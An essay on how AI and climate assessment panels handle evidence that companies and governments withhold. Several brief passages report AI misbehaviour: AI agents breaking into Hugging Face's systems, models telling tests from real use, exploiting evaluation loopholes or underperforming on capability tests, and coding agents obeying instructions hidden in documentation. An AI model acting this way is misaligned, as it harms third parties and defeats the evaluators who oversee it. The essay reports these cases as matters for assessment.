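# Scientific assessment panels and secret evidence about AI

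## What a scientific assessment panel is, and the three panels compared here

A scientific assessment panel is a group of experts that judges the state of knowledge in a field from existing research. Governments set up such panels because the literature on a subject like climate change or artificial intelligence (AI) is too large, technical and contradictory for officials to assess themselves. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Two younger bodies do similar work on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All three depend on research that their members can read. This is a problem for the two AI panels, because companies and governments hold much of the most important evidence about the most capable systems and often have no duty to publish it.

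Panels all work in much the same order. The members decide what the assessment will cover, search the literature, compare studies on the same point, judge how reliable the results are, and write a text that outside reviewers then criticise. Panels differ in what they count as literature. A panel runs no experiments and has no power to enter a laboratory, demand a document or forbid a product, which separates it from a regulator or an inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on its own panel, that panel does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

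The UN panel's treatment of jobs is a small example of how a panel assesses existing research. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms. Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI's effects on employment were near zero in Danish data. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) compared the two results, interpreted the difference as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions, and listed labour markets among the subjects on which research does not yet allow a clear conclusion. The members contributed this comparison and a judgement of how strong a conclusion it supports, but collected no data of their own.

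### The three panels

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. Their delegates meet in plenary to elect a chair (since 2023 the British energy researcher Jim Skea) and decide what the next report will cover. Hundreds of scientists then write it without pay. A full assessment takes most of a decade; the first appeared in 1990 and the sixth ended in 2023. Each main volume opens with a summary for policymakers, which the delegates approve sentence by sentence.

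The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The government commissioned the report and chose Yoshua Bengio as chair. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The government published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, on 17 May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026, with shorter updates in between.

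The word "panel" fits this body a little loosely. More than 30 writers produce the text, under Bengio and two lead writers, and they have full discretion over its content. A separate Expert Advisory Panel, nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN, comments on drafts but has no power of approval. The procedures that accompany the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) let the writers note dissenting views in the text where disagreement persists. The secretariat is split between the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded.

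The United States did not nominate an adviser for the 2026 edition, although American academics write for it and advise its chair, and American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the draft. So people who work for the main holders of unpublished results read the text before it appears and can object to it, but the writers have no matching right to read those results.

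The third panel's founding document is Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025. The resolution gave the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the task of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It barred UN employees from membership and allowed no more than two members of one nationality or one affiliation. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States.

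On 3 March 2026 the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Assembly had asked for one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The preliminary report came out on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum to which the panel reports. At the launch Ressa told journalists that the members had written the report in about a month and a half and that its figures ran through May, according to the machine-made transcript of the UN's *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

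The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and governments do not negotiate its text. Bengio explained at the same briefing that people who had seen the "political wrangling around the executive summary of the IPCC" had advised the panel to keep the science apart from the policy. The members do negotiate among themselves. Ressa described the outcome as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", the minimum on which all 40 agreed. The panel's own disclaimer sets a looser standard, under which the report represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point. The result is a floor in the sense that agreement among 40 people tends to remove the most alarming claims from the evidence they have read. It is not a floor for results they have not read, which might make the picture worse or better.

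The panel may also issue shorter reports between the annual ones. In September 2026 it presented one in New York on AI agents, which are systems that act on their own towards a goal, and the risk of losing control over them. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel focused on an incident that summer in which agents, some of them OpenAI's, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI and became public within days. If the agents had misbehaved only inside a company's own test network, the panel might have had nothing to assess.

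Voluntary contributions fund the panel, which lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors. The Assembly required members to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who also financed the AI companies it assesses. This allegation concerns the panel's independence and has little to do with its access to evidence, since sharing a funder with a company does not entitle anyone to read the company's test results.

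The two AI bodies have separate origins but share people and sources. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two more members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Report. The UN panel also cites that Report for some of its central claims, including that companies know far more than society does about the safety of their systems. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent bodies would be.

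### Withheld evidence

Withheld evidence is evidence that exists but that a panel cannot see. Who holds it, the legal basis for withholding it and the possible remedies depend on why the panel cannot see it.

Proprietary evidence is data or results that a company holds and may lawfully keep to itself. Much of the evidence about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, starts out proprietary because private firms build nearly all of these systems. According to figures used by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 91% of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector. Developers test models before release, use some versions internally that nobody else can buy, and see how customers use the versions on sale. Some laws require them to disclose part of this evidence. Beyond that, the panel found, government experts mainly receive the testing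 data that developers choose to share.

In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues could report this, but disclosure was partial because the companies ran the tests and decided how many of the questions, scores and methods to publish. A company can quickly reverse such a decision by publishing a result it has withheld or showing it to an outsider who signs a confidentiality agreement.

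Classified evidence is information that a state restricts by law to people with a security clearance. A scientist who produces a classified result cannot release it on her own authority, and in most countries doing so is a crime. A government might classify its own measurements of what a commercial model can do in a cyberattack, or its intelligence about another country's models. Signing a confidentiality agreement does not give a person access to this evidence. Each state also grants its own clearances, and it is hard to imagine one state granting them to 40 people from 37 countries.

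The border between the two kinds is not always clear. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI first offered its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, compare this with an earlier directive in which the government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. Restricting access to a model differs from classifying facts about it, but the government would decide whether to publish or classify whatever officials measured during such a period, even though the model belonged to a company and went on sale soon afterwards.

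The last kind is evidence from a secret project, a state-run or international effort to develop frontier AI whose results are not published. Both restrictions may apply to it at once, because private contractors would probably do much of the work and keep rights over their methods, while the state classified the results. A contractor willing to publish would then still need the state's permission, and a state willing to declassify might still owe the contractor confidentiality. Outside researchers can rent and test a commercial model even if its developer publishes little, and journalists can talk to its users. They could do neither with a secret project, because it would have no product on the market.

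The UN panel faces a further obstacle because the General Assembly confined its work to the non-military domain. A secret project under a defence ministry would therefore lie outside the panel's mandate even if the members had all the documents. The panel's preliminary report already applies this limit by leaving out military AI, autonomous weapons, and military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies.

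Withheld evidence is a different problem from the evidence dilemma, which both AI bodies put at the centre of their reports. In that dilemma, policymakers must either act early on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. It arises mostly because nobody has yet done the research or because the effects have not yet appeared, and both can be resolved with time and money. When evidence is withheld, somebody already knows at least a good part of the answer, and more outside research may be a slow and expensive way to rediscover it. The UN panel's list of evidence gaps includes both problems. Nobody yet knows whether gains on single tasks will add up to growth across whole economies. The panel also describes the actual extent of the risk from non-state actors misusing biology as poorly understood, but companies already hold some of the relevant measurements.

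The two employment studies show why the distinction matters for a panel's conclusions. Both were public, so the panel could see that they pointed in different directions. If the Danish figures had belonged to a company that kept them private, the panel would have seen only the American decline. Its members could have followed every step of their procedure correctly and might still have told governments that AI was costing young people their jobs. The error would have come from which results reached them, and nothing in the published literature would have revealed it. With frontier AI, the missing results may be the decisive ones, and with a secret project, nearly all the results would be missing. What can a panel soundly conclude from published work when the decisive results are not published?

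## What evidence each panel is allowed to use

The IPCC has detailed written rules on what evidence its authors may use, which it tightened after a mistake about glaciers became a public embarrassment. The International AI Safety Report describes the evidence it considers in a few sentences, and the UN panel has little more than a phrase in its founding resolution. These differences matter most when authors must decide whether they can use secret evidence. For example, a company might test an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities and offer to show a panel's authors the results on condition that nobody else sees them.

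### The IPCC's rules on literature

The IPCC's rules on evidence are in Appendix A to its governing principles, as amended (IPCC, 2013). Several people handle a source before it enters the reference list, starting with the lead authors, the scientists who write a chapter. Experts send them results directly and support these as far as possible with peer-reviewed work, meaning articles that independent specialists checked before publication. Experts who rely on unpublished material should enclose copies and explain how others can obtain it.

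Under Annex 2 of the appendix, authors should give priority to peer-reviewed literature if it is available. They may also use grey literature, which is material not published in peer-reviewed journals, such as company documents. The annex mentions conference proceedings and reports from governments, industry and research institutions. A climate assessment could hardly do without these sources, because ministries, agencies and firms hold much of the knowledge about energy costs, national emissions and flood defences. Authors who use grey literature have an extra responsibility under the annex to make sure that it is sound.

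Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. Blogs, social networks, broadcasts and personal communications of scientific results are unacceptable, so an author cannot cite what a colleague told her over the telephone, however reliable the colleague.

Appendix A allows unpublished material, even if nobody can buy or download it, as long as it is available to experts and reviewers and the authors can fully justify its inclusion. The author sends the full reference and a copy to the Technical Support Unit, the staff serving the working group that is writing the volume. During the review, the working group's co-chairs give the source to any reviewer who asks for it. After publication, the secretariat keeps a copy in case somebody alleges an error. Articles that a journal is still processing at the time of the review go through the same procedure.

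An IPCC source does not have to be public, but reviewers must be able to read it. The working groups must invite as wide a group of experts as possible to the first round of review, which normally lasts eight weeks. They then send a revised draft back to the experts and to all member governments for at least another eight weeks. If an AI panel worked under these rules, specialists at rival companies and officials of 195 governments could all request a copy of an unpublished evaluation, so few companies would still regard it as confidential. The IPCC keeps its own drafts confidential during review, but after accepting a report it publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

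Each report also has a cut-off date, after which authors may not add literature. Appendix A mentions this date but doesn't set it, because every report needs its own. For the physical-science volume of the sixth assessment, authors could use only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, about six months before the volume came out.

The cut-off date also limits corrections. Under a 2011 protocol, anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat, and if the chapter's authors dispute it, people who did not write the chapter examine the claim. But the protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, not new findings or knowledge that became available after the cut-off date. If a company published a result that contradicted a chapter a year after the chapter appeared, and had held the result all along, the chapter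 would still contain no error in the IPCC's sense. The correction would have to wait for the next report on the subject.

### How a false date entered the 2007 report

The IPCC already had a procedure for grey literature when it published its fourth assessment in 2007. In the volume on impacts, the chapter on Asia said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, which had it from the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who later described his remark as speculative. Nobody in this chain had measured or modelled a disappearance by 2035.

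The chapter also forecast that the glaciers' total area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. These areas match a 1996 estimate by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, but he was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350.

In a letter to *Science* in January 2010, the glaciologist Graham Cogley and three colleagues calculated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 only if they melted 25 times faster than they had between 1960 and 1999. The IPCC's leaders conceded the same month that the chapter's authors had not properly applied the panel's standards of evidence. During the review before publication, the Japanese government had asked how certain the 2035 date was, but the authors left it in.

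The false date appeared in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages, and not in the summary for policymakers. The error still damaged the IPCC, partly because it became public weeks after the failed Copenhagen climate summit. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee led by the economist Harold Shapiro reported that August.

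The committee blamed the authors for not considering the critical comments carefully enough, and the review editors, whose job is to see that authors deal with comments, for letting this pass. It did not recommend banning grey literature. A ban would have removed much of the evidence on impacts and on ways to cut emissions. The committee cited an analysis of the 2001 assessment, which found that peer-reviewed articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science but only 36% in the volume on cutting emissions. It asked the IPCC to give authors more specific guidance on judging grey literature, to say which types were unacceptable, and to flag unpublished and non-peer-reviewed material in its reports.

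The IPCC acted on most of this advice. An IPCC task group had recorded in 2010, before the committee reported, that the working groups were already giving authors guidance notes on literature. The IPCC (2011) then adopted a revised Appendix A and measures on the quality of review at its session in Kampala. Annex 2 of the appendix had previously covered only "non-published/non-peer-reviewed sources". The new annex covers all literature, so chapter teams must now check the quality of journal articles too. It also contains the list of unacceptable sources, but it does not require authors to flag grey literature, and the reference list does not separate types of source.

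The present rules would probably have stopped the glacier claim. WWF's report would still be admissible because it is the work of an organisation, but the magazine article would not be, and neither would Hasnain's remark if he had made it directly to an author. An author would have repeated the mistake by trusting WWF instead of following the annex and checking the validity of its statement, which would have led them to the magazine.

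Every document in the chain was public, so the error did not come from secrecy. The reviewers could have read the WWF report but apparently did not follow it up. Because the documents were public, people outside the IPCC could trace the date back to a single remark, which led the IPCC to withdraw it. If the IPCC had relied on a confidential report, they could not have traced the date any further than that report.

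### Source criteria in the International AI Safety Report

AI research moves too fast for a strict preference for peer review. A journal may take a year to publish an article, and by then the model it describes may no longer be sold. The interim edition, which the UK government published in May 2024, acknowledged that not all its sources were peer-reviewed and committed to citing only high-quality ones. By its six criteria, a high-quality source makes an original contribution that advances the field, engages comprehensively with the existing literature, discusses possible objections in good faith, describes its methods clearly, points out their limitations, and has been influential in the scientific community.

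Most of these criteria concern the quality of the reasoning, and a careful company document could meet them as well as a university paper. Influence is different because it depends on how other scientists have responded to the work. It favours older and better-known research, and a result that nobody outside a company has seen cannot meet it. The writers presented the six criteria as examples of what makes a source good, but did not explain whether a source had to meet all of them or who would check.

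The 2026 edition gives less guidance on quality and more on timing. Bengio and colleagues state in their introduction that they used scientific, technical and socio-economic evidence "published before December 2025", and they do not repeat the six criteria there. The report was published about two months after this cut-off, a third of the IPCC's interval. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the evidence is uneven. Research on AI-generated media and cybersecurity is robust, but for risks from future capabilities they had to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

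"Published" here includes work that has not been peer-reviewed. The reference list has many preprints, which are papers posted online before or without peer review. It also has system cards, which developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards, including those for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both would count as grey literature under the IPCC's rules. Bengio and colleagues admit them on the same terms as journal articles, but put an asterisk on any paper published by a for-profit AI company or with more than half its authors at one.

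The asterisks are close to the flag that the InterAcademy Council wanted from the IPCC and did not get. They also show roughly how much the writers relied on company material. Of the first 76 entries in the list, 37 have an asterisk. That share overstates the dependence, because many of these entries only identify products in a table of examples, and a product's existence doesn't need independent evidence.

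The marking also has gaps. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk, although most of its authors worked at Google. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models with human feedback has none either. Both papers appeared at a peer-reviewed conference, while every marked entry among the first 76 is a preprint or a company's own document. In practice, the asterisk seems to identify company work that has not been peer reviewed, which is a narrower category than the definition covers.

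Besides marking the list, the writers sometimes name the origin of a claim in the text. For example, they attribute the finding that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations to "security analyses by AI companies". A reader can see from this wording that the firms with the best view of the misuse are also the ones whose products are misused, but cannot judge from it whether a firm reported every case it found.

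The 2026 edition also contains some material produced for the report. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, helped to develop forecasts of AI capabilities, and the OECD supplied four scenarios for the years to 2030. The writers can therefore publish new work in the report itself. A developer could in principle release a result in the same way, but the result would then be public.

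Industry can also influence the text through review. A company reviewer who knows of an unpublished result may object to a sentence that the result contradicts, and the writers incorporate such comments "where appropriate". The IPCC publishes its review comments, so a reader could later find such an exchange. Bengio and colleagues don't mention publishing comments when they describe their process, so their readers may be unable to tell whether unpublished knowledge changed a sentence.

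### The UN panel's mandate

The UN panel's founding resolution has no rules on which literature the panel can use. The UN General Assembly asked for "evidence-based" assessments of existing research, guided by principles that include scientific credibility and rigour. It did not define research, express a preference for peer-reviewed work, set a cut-off date or provide for outside reviewers, though it allowed the panel to consult external experts informally. The word "existing" does not clearly rule out unpublished research, such as test results in a company's files.

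The one firm restriction is the non-military limit, which became firmer as governments negotiated the text in 2025. In the second revised draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, the words "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had decided to create the panel. Strictly read, those words described the Compact, so delegates could have disagreed about whether the panel inherited the limit.

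The final resolution leaves much less room for this dispute. The Assembly adopted it "bearing in mind" that the activities of the panel and of the Global Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain" and do not refer to AI for military purposes. These words are in the preamble, where a UN resolution gives background and reasons, and the numbered paragraph that sets the panel's task contains no such exception. The panel might have used this to argue that its task included military AI, but its members instead describe the resolution as an explicit limit on their work.

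Between the second revised draft and the final text, the negotiators also added the term "evidence-based" and permission to consult outside experts. So they reconsidered how the panel should work but still left the choice of sources to its members.

The non-military limit was hard to apply to chemical and biological weapons, because both militaries and criminals might want them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI excluded military use but still covered misuse by non-state actors.

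This rule divides the evidence by who would use the weapon, but a single test result can apply to more than one kind of user. Suppose an evaluation shows that a model gives correct advice on growing a dangerous virus. The result bears on what a lone graduate student could do and also on what a state weapons programme could do, although the state already employs experts and may gain less. The panel may discuss the student but not the state, so its readers might learn only half of what the evaluation implies. The members announced no similar division for cyberattacks, which armed forces also carry out.

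The interim International AI Safety Report also left out military uses, on the ground that other forums deal with them. The report set its own scope, which later editions were free to change, whereas the UN panel would need the General Assembly to change its mandate.

The limit applies to a study's topic, whatever its source, so the panel could presumably cite a defence laboratory's published research on online fraud. But governments tend to keep studies of military uses secret, so the mandate and the secrecy laws would often exclude the same documents.

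### Developers as sources for the UN panel

The panel's reference list shows what evidence its members accepted in the absence of rules. The members write in their opening chapter that leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed internally defined risk thresholds, citing Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and two Google DeepMind publications on its *Frontier Safety Framework*. They then criticise the developers for defining these thresholds themselves, without standardised evaluation or external verification. For this they cite Anthropic's technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview and its announcement of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using the model to secure critical software.

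All six references are therefore the developers' own documents. These are the best evidence for some questions, such as what thresholds OpenAI has set. But the claim that companies have begun to restrict models is about conduct, and a policy is only evidence of what a company has promised to do. Confirming the claim would require knowing which models crossed a threshold in internal tests and what the company then did with them. The panel could not have looked this up because, as the panel itself complained, external verification is lacking.

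Other statements rest on sources more independent of the companies. The members took benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and figures on the private sector's share of new models from Stanford University's *AI Index*. They also used sources that the IPCC would discourage, such as a Reuters news story about an analyst's note, which they cite for the claim that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The story may well be right, but it is a journalist's account of somebody else's estimate, and the WWF report's source for the year 2035 was also journalism.

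The list also shows signs of haste. It includes both the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report and the *AI Index* twice, under different numbers. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, appears once as a web post and once as a conference paper. A reader who takes each number for a separate piece of evidence will think the support is broader than it is, though the repeats don't make any finding wrong. An IPCC chapter has two to four review editors, two rounds of comments and staff to deal with references, while the UN panel wrote its whole report in about a month and a half.

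### A confidential evaluation under the three sets of rules

The company from the opening of this section will show its finished evaluation only to the authors. Under the IPCC's rules, they would have to refuse it as a source. Unpublished material must be available to reviewers, and the co-chairs could not share the evaluation with a reviewer who asked for it without breaking their word to the company. A private briefing would not help, because personal communications are not acceptable sources either. The company might offer to let reviewers read the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement. Appendix A neither provides for this nor forbids it, and the IPCC would have to decide whether a source counts as available to a reviewer who declines to sign.

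The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which judges whether substances cause cancer, is stricter still. It excludes unpublished studies even if reviewers could see them.

The International AI Safety Report would also have to leave the evaluation out if it kept to its own description of its evidence as published work. This test is simpler than the IPCC's, and showing the document to more reviewers would not change the result. The report could cite the evaluation, with an asterisk, on the day the company posted it on its website, even without peer review.

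The UN panel could probably accept the offer. The resolution does not confine members to published research, and they may consult outsiders informally and have full discretion over the content of their report. The obstacle would be the principle of scientific credibility and rigour. To join a consensus on the evaluation, members who had not read it would have to trust those who had, and governments would have to trust the whole panel. The non-military limit would exclude the evaluation if it concerned a state's use of the model for weapons.

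Refusing to use a private document can still cause problems, because the authors may already have read it. Suppose it contradicts the published studies. Under Appendix A, IPCC authors base their stated confidence mainly on the strength of the evidence and the level of agreement in the literature, so a private document should not change their confidence rating. They could then publish a conclusion they had good reason to doubt. They could also soften the wording without giving a reason, but then the secret evidence would shape the report and no reader or reviewer could check it. Declining to read the document at all would be more honest, but the panel would give up evidence that might be better than anything in the literature.

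The best argument for the IPCC's rule is that reviewers can catch what authors miss, though in 2007 a reviewer's question was not enough. The strongest objection is that the rule was written for a field where most of the important measurements end up in journals. AI developers make many of the important measurements in their field and may never publish them. Under each of these rules, the company decides whether the authors can use the evaluation. It could satisfy all three bodies by publishing it, perhaps without the details that would help an attacker.

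## Which evidence about frontier AI is public and which is withheld

Anyone can read or measure some of the evidence about a frontier model. The developer selects and publishes some more, regulators receive some in confidence, and the rest never leaves the company. A panel that works from published research sees the public evidence, including what the developer chose to publish, and at best a summary of what regulators received.

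### Evidence that anybody can read or measure

Public evidence includes scientific papers, scores on benchmarks (standardised tests of a model's abilities) and the results of experiments that outsiders run on products they can buy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI begins its findings with benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models answered about 95% correctly by spring 2026, up from 36% in 2023. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

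Outsiders can study failures too. The panel cites research on coding agents, which write and run software for their users. The researchers needed only a copy of the product to show that when attackers hid instructions in documentation or code the agents would read, widely used agents ran malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

Some developers also release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Researchers can then test the model on their own machines for as long as they like, and the developer can't withdraw it. But researchers can't learn from the weights which tests the developer ran before release, or much about the training data.

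Public tests become less useful over time. Models may memorise the answers during training, and the best ones now score so close to 100% on some benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them. The panel notes that testers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. Withholding the questions makes the evidence better, but readers have to trust the tester about what was asked.

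### Evidence that developers select

The public evidence includes system cards, risk reports, in which a company assesses the dangers of its own systems, and safety frameworks, in which it explains how it plans to manage them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of this publishing is voluntary, and even where a law requires a document, the company usually decides which tests to run and how much detail to give.

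Outsiders could check only part of the evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model the UN panel uses to illustrate dangerous cyber capabilities. Access was limited to a group of organisations, so most researchers could not repeat the tests, but they could check some of the consequences. The panel reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, and anybody can inspect the code of both programs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had its own records of fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it started using advanced models to look for them.

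Mozilla's count is good evidence that the model can find flaws, but it doesn't show what else Anthropic saw in its tests. A partner knows what a model did for it, but only the developer knows about the tests that went badly or the results it left out.

### Evidence that goes to regulators in confidence

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may remove trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger public safety, cybersecurity or national security.

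Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and large developers must regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their models inside the company. The act exempts these reports and summaries from California's public-records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

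The European Union divides the evidence in a similar way. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Those that sign the code's safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the AI Act requires officials to protect confidential information.

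An official in Sacramento or Brussels may therefore know a result that no panel member knows. These laws help governments more than they help panels, although California's first annual report might appear in time for the UN panel to use it in 2027. The report's aggregate data would show how many incidents developers reported, but probably not which model was involved or how serious each case was.

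### Evidence that stays inside the company

A system card normally accompanies a release, so there may be no card for a model that a company tests but never sells. Cards may also leave out earlier versions, abandoned experiments and the logs of agents that staff use for their own work. Under SB 53, the state receives a summary of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying results.

Some of the UN panel's most consequential claims depend on figures from this last group. The panel writes that developers "reportedly" use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback to accelerate progress. Only the developers can count their code, and outsiders can't tell how they do it. The panel has similar difficulty establishing how many people use AI, because several companies report hundreds of millions of users but none publishes a total that can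 be compared across providers. The panel suggests that developers give national statistical offices more access so that countries can measure AI's effects on jobs and productivity.

Outsiders also cannot inspect the internals of most leading models. Researchers have trained classifiers, small programs that sort inputs into categories, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it is being honest. The panel lists such classifiers among the methods for finding dangerous behaviour that a model hides. But outsiders can check one on a closed model only if the developer gives them much more access than paying customers get.

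### A measure of openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual attempt to measure how much developers disclose. Foundation models, which are large, broadly trained and usable for many purposes, include frontier AI and some less capable systems. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific question, such as how much water the final training run used or which outside organisations evaluated the model before release. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

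Seven companies reported on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves. They used an AI agent to find documents they might have missed and manually checked everything it found. They also gave companies the chance to clarify their practices.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score (of 100) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
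| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues think these large companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but still scored only 32 and 26.

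The fall in the average score since 2024 is partly an artefact, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and set a higher bar for several of them. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a results page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. In 2024, companies had made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators while preparing these reports. The index therefore measures openness and, to some extent, a company's willingness to cooperate with the people who compile it.

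For a panel judging danger, the results on testing are more useful than the average score. Only 14 of the 100 indicators concern a model's capabilities, its risks and the measures against them, and each has the same weight as the indicator for water used in training. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

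Legal pressure seems to have had little effect on this part so far. Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that didn't, but mostly because they published more about topics such as their usage policies. The more open companies may also have been more willing to sign.

The index covers each company's flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5, among others. A developer could earn every point for testing on one of these models while keeping all its test results on the next one secret. So a score of 41 out of 100 doesn't mean that 41% of the evidence is public. The researchers can only score answers to questions they thought to ask, and nobody outside the companies knows how much evidence those questions miss.

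### Information asymmetry

Both AI bodies acknowledge that they see only part of the evidence. The UN panel calls this information asymmetry and lists it first among the obstacles to measuring AI. Only developers have a full view of their systems, and they also design most of the methods others use to judge whether those systems are safe. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent organisations assess to a common standard, and concludes that without such assessment, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

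Independent assessment would mainly help regulators. A medicines agency can demand a company's trial data and still keep much of it confidential. Similarly, if AI developers had to submit to independent tests, the UN panel could cite a more trustworthy conclusion but might still not see the results behind it.

The panel cites Bengio and colleagues, who discuss the asymmetry in their chapters on risk management, so the two bodies are repeating one claim. The transparency index supports it with measurements, but three of its eight authors (Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Nestor Maslej) also wrote for the 2026 Report. This overlap is less worrying because the claim is easy to check. Anyone who looks for a list of the data used to train a leading commercial model will usually not find one.

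Developers may not know everything the panels would like to know. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often than before, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The UN panel adds that a model might lower its score on a test of dangerous capabilities, either because somebody instructed it to or without being told to. A company's confidential files may therefore contain wrong answers about a model, and a panel with full access would receive those too.

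### Delay and withholding

The evidence dilemma is that governments must act on thin evidence or risk acting too late. It would exist even if developers published everything immediately, because evidence takes time to emerge. According to Bengio and colleagues, governments that act too early can entrench measures that don't work.

Evidence from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may go out of date quickly. The panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The figures in the panel's July report ran through May 2026, and its next annual report for the Global Dialogue will be published in May 2027. If the trend held for those 12 months, agents would by then complete tasks about three to eight times as long. Progress may slow, but the agents described in the July report could be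 much weaker than those in use by the spring of 2027. Shorter briefs between the annual reports reduce this problem.

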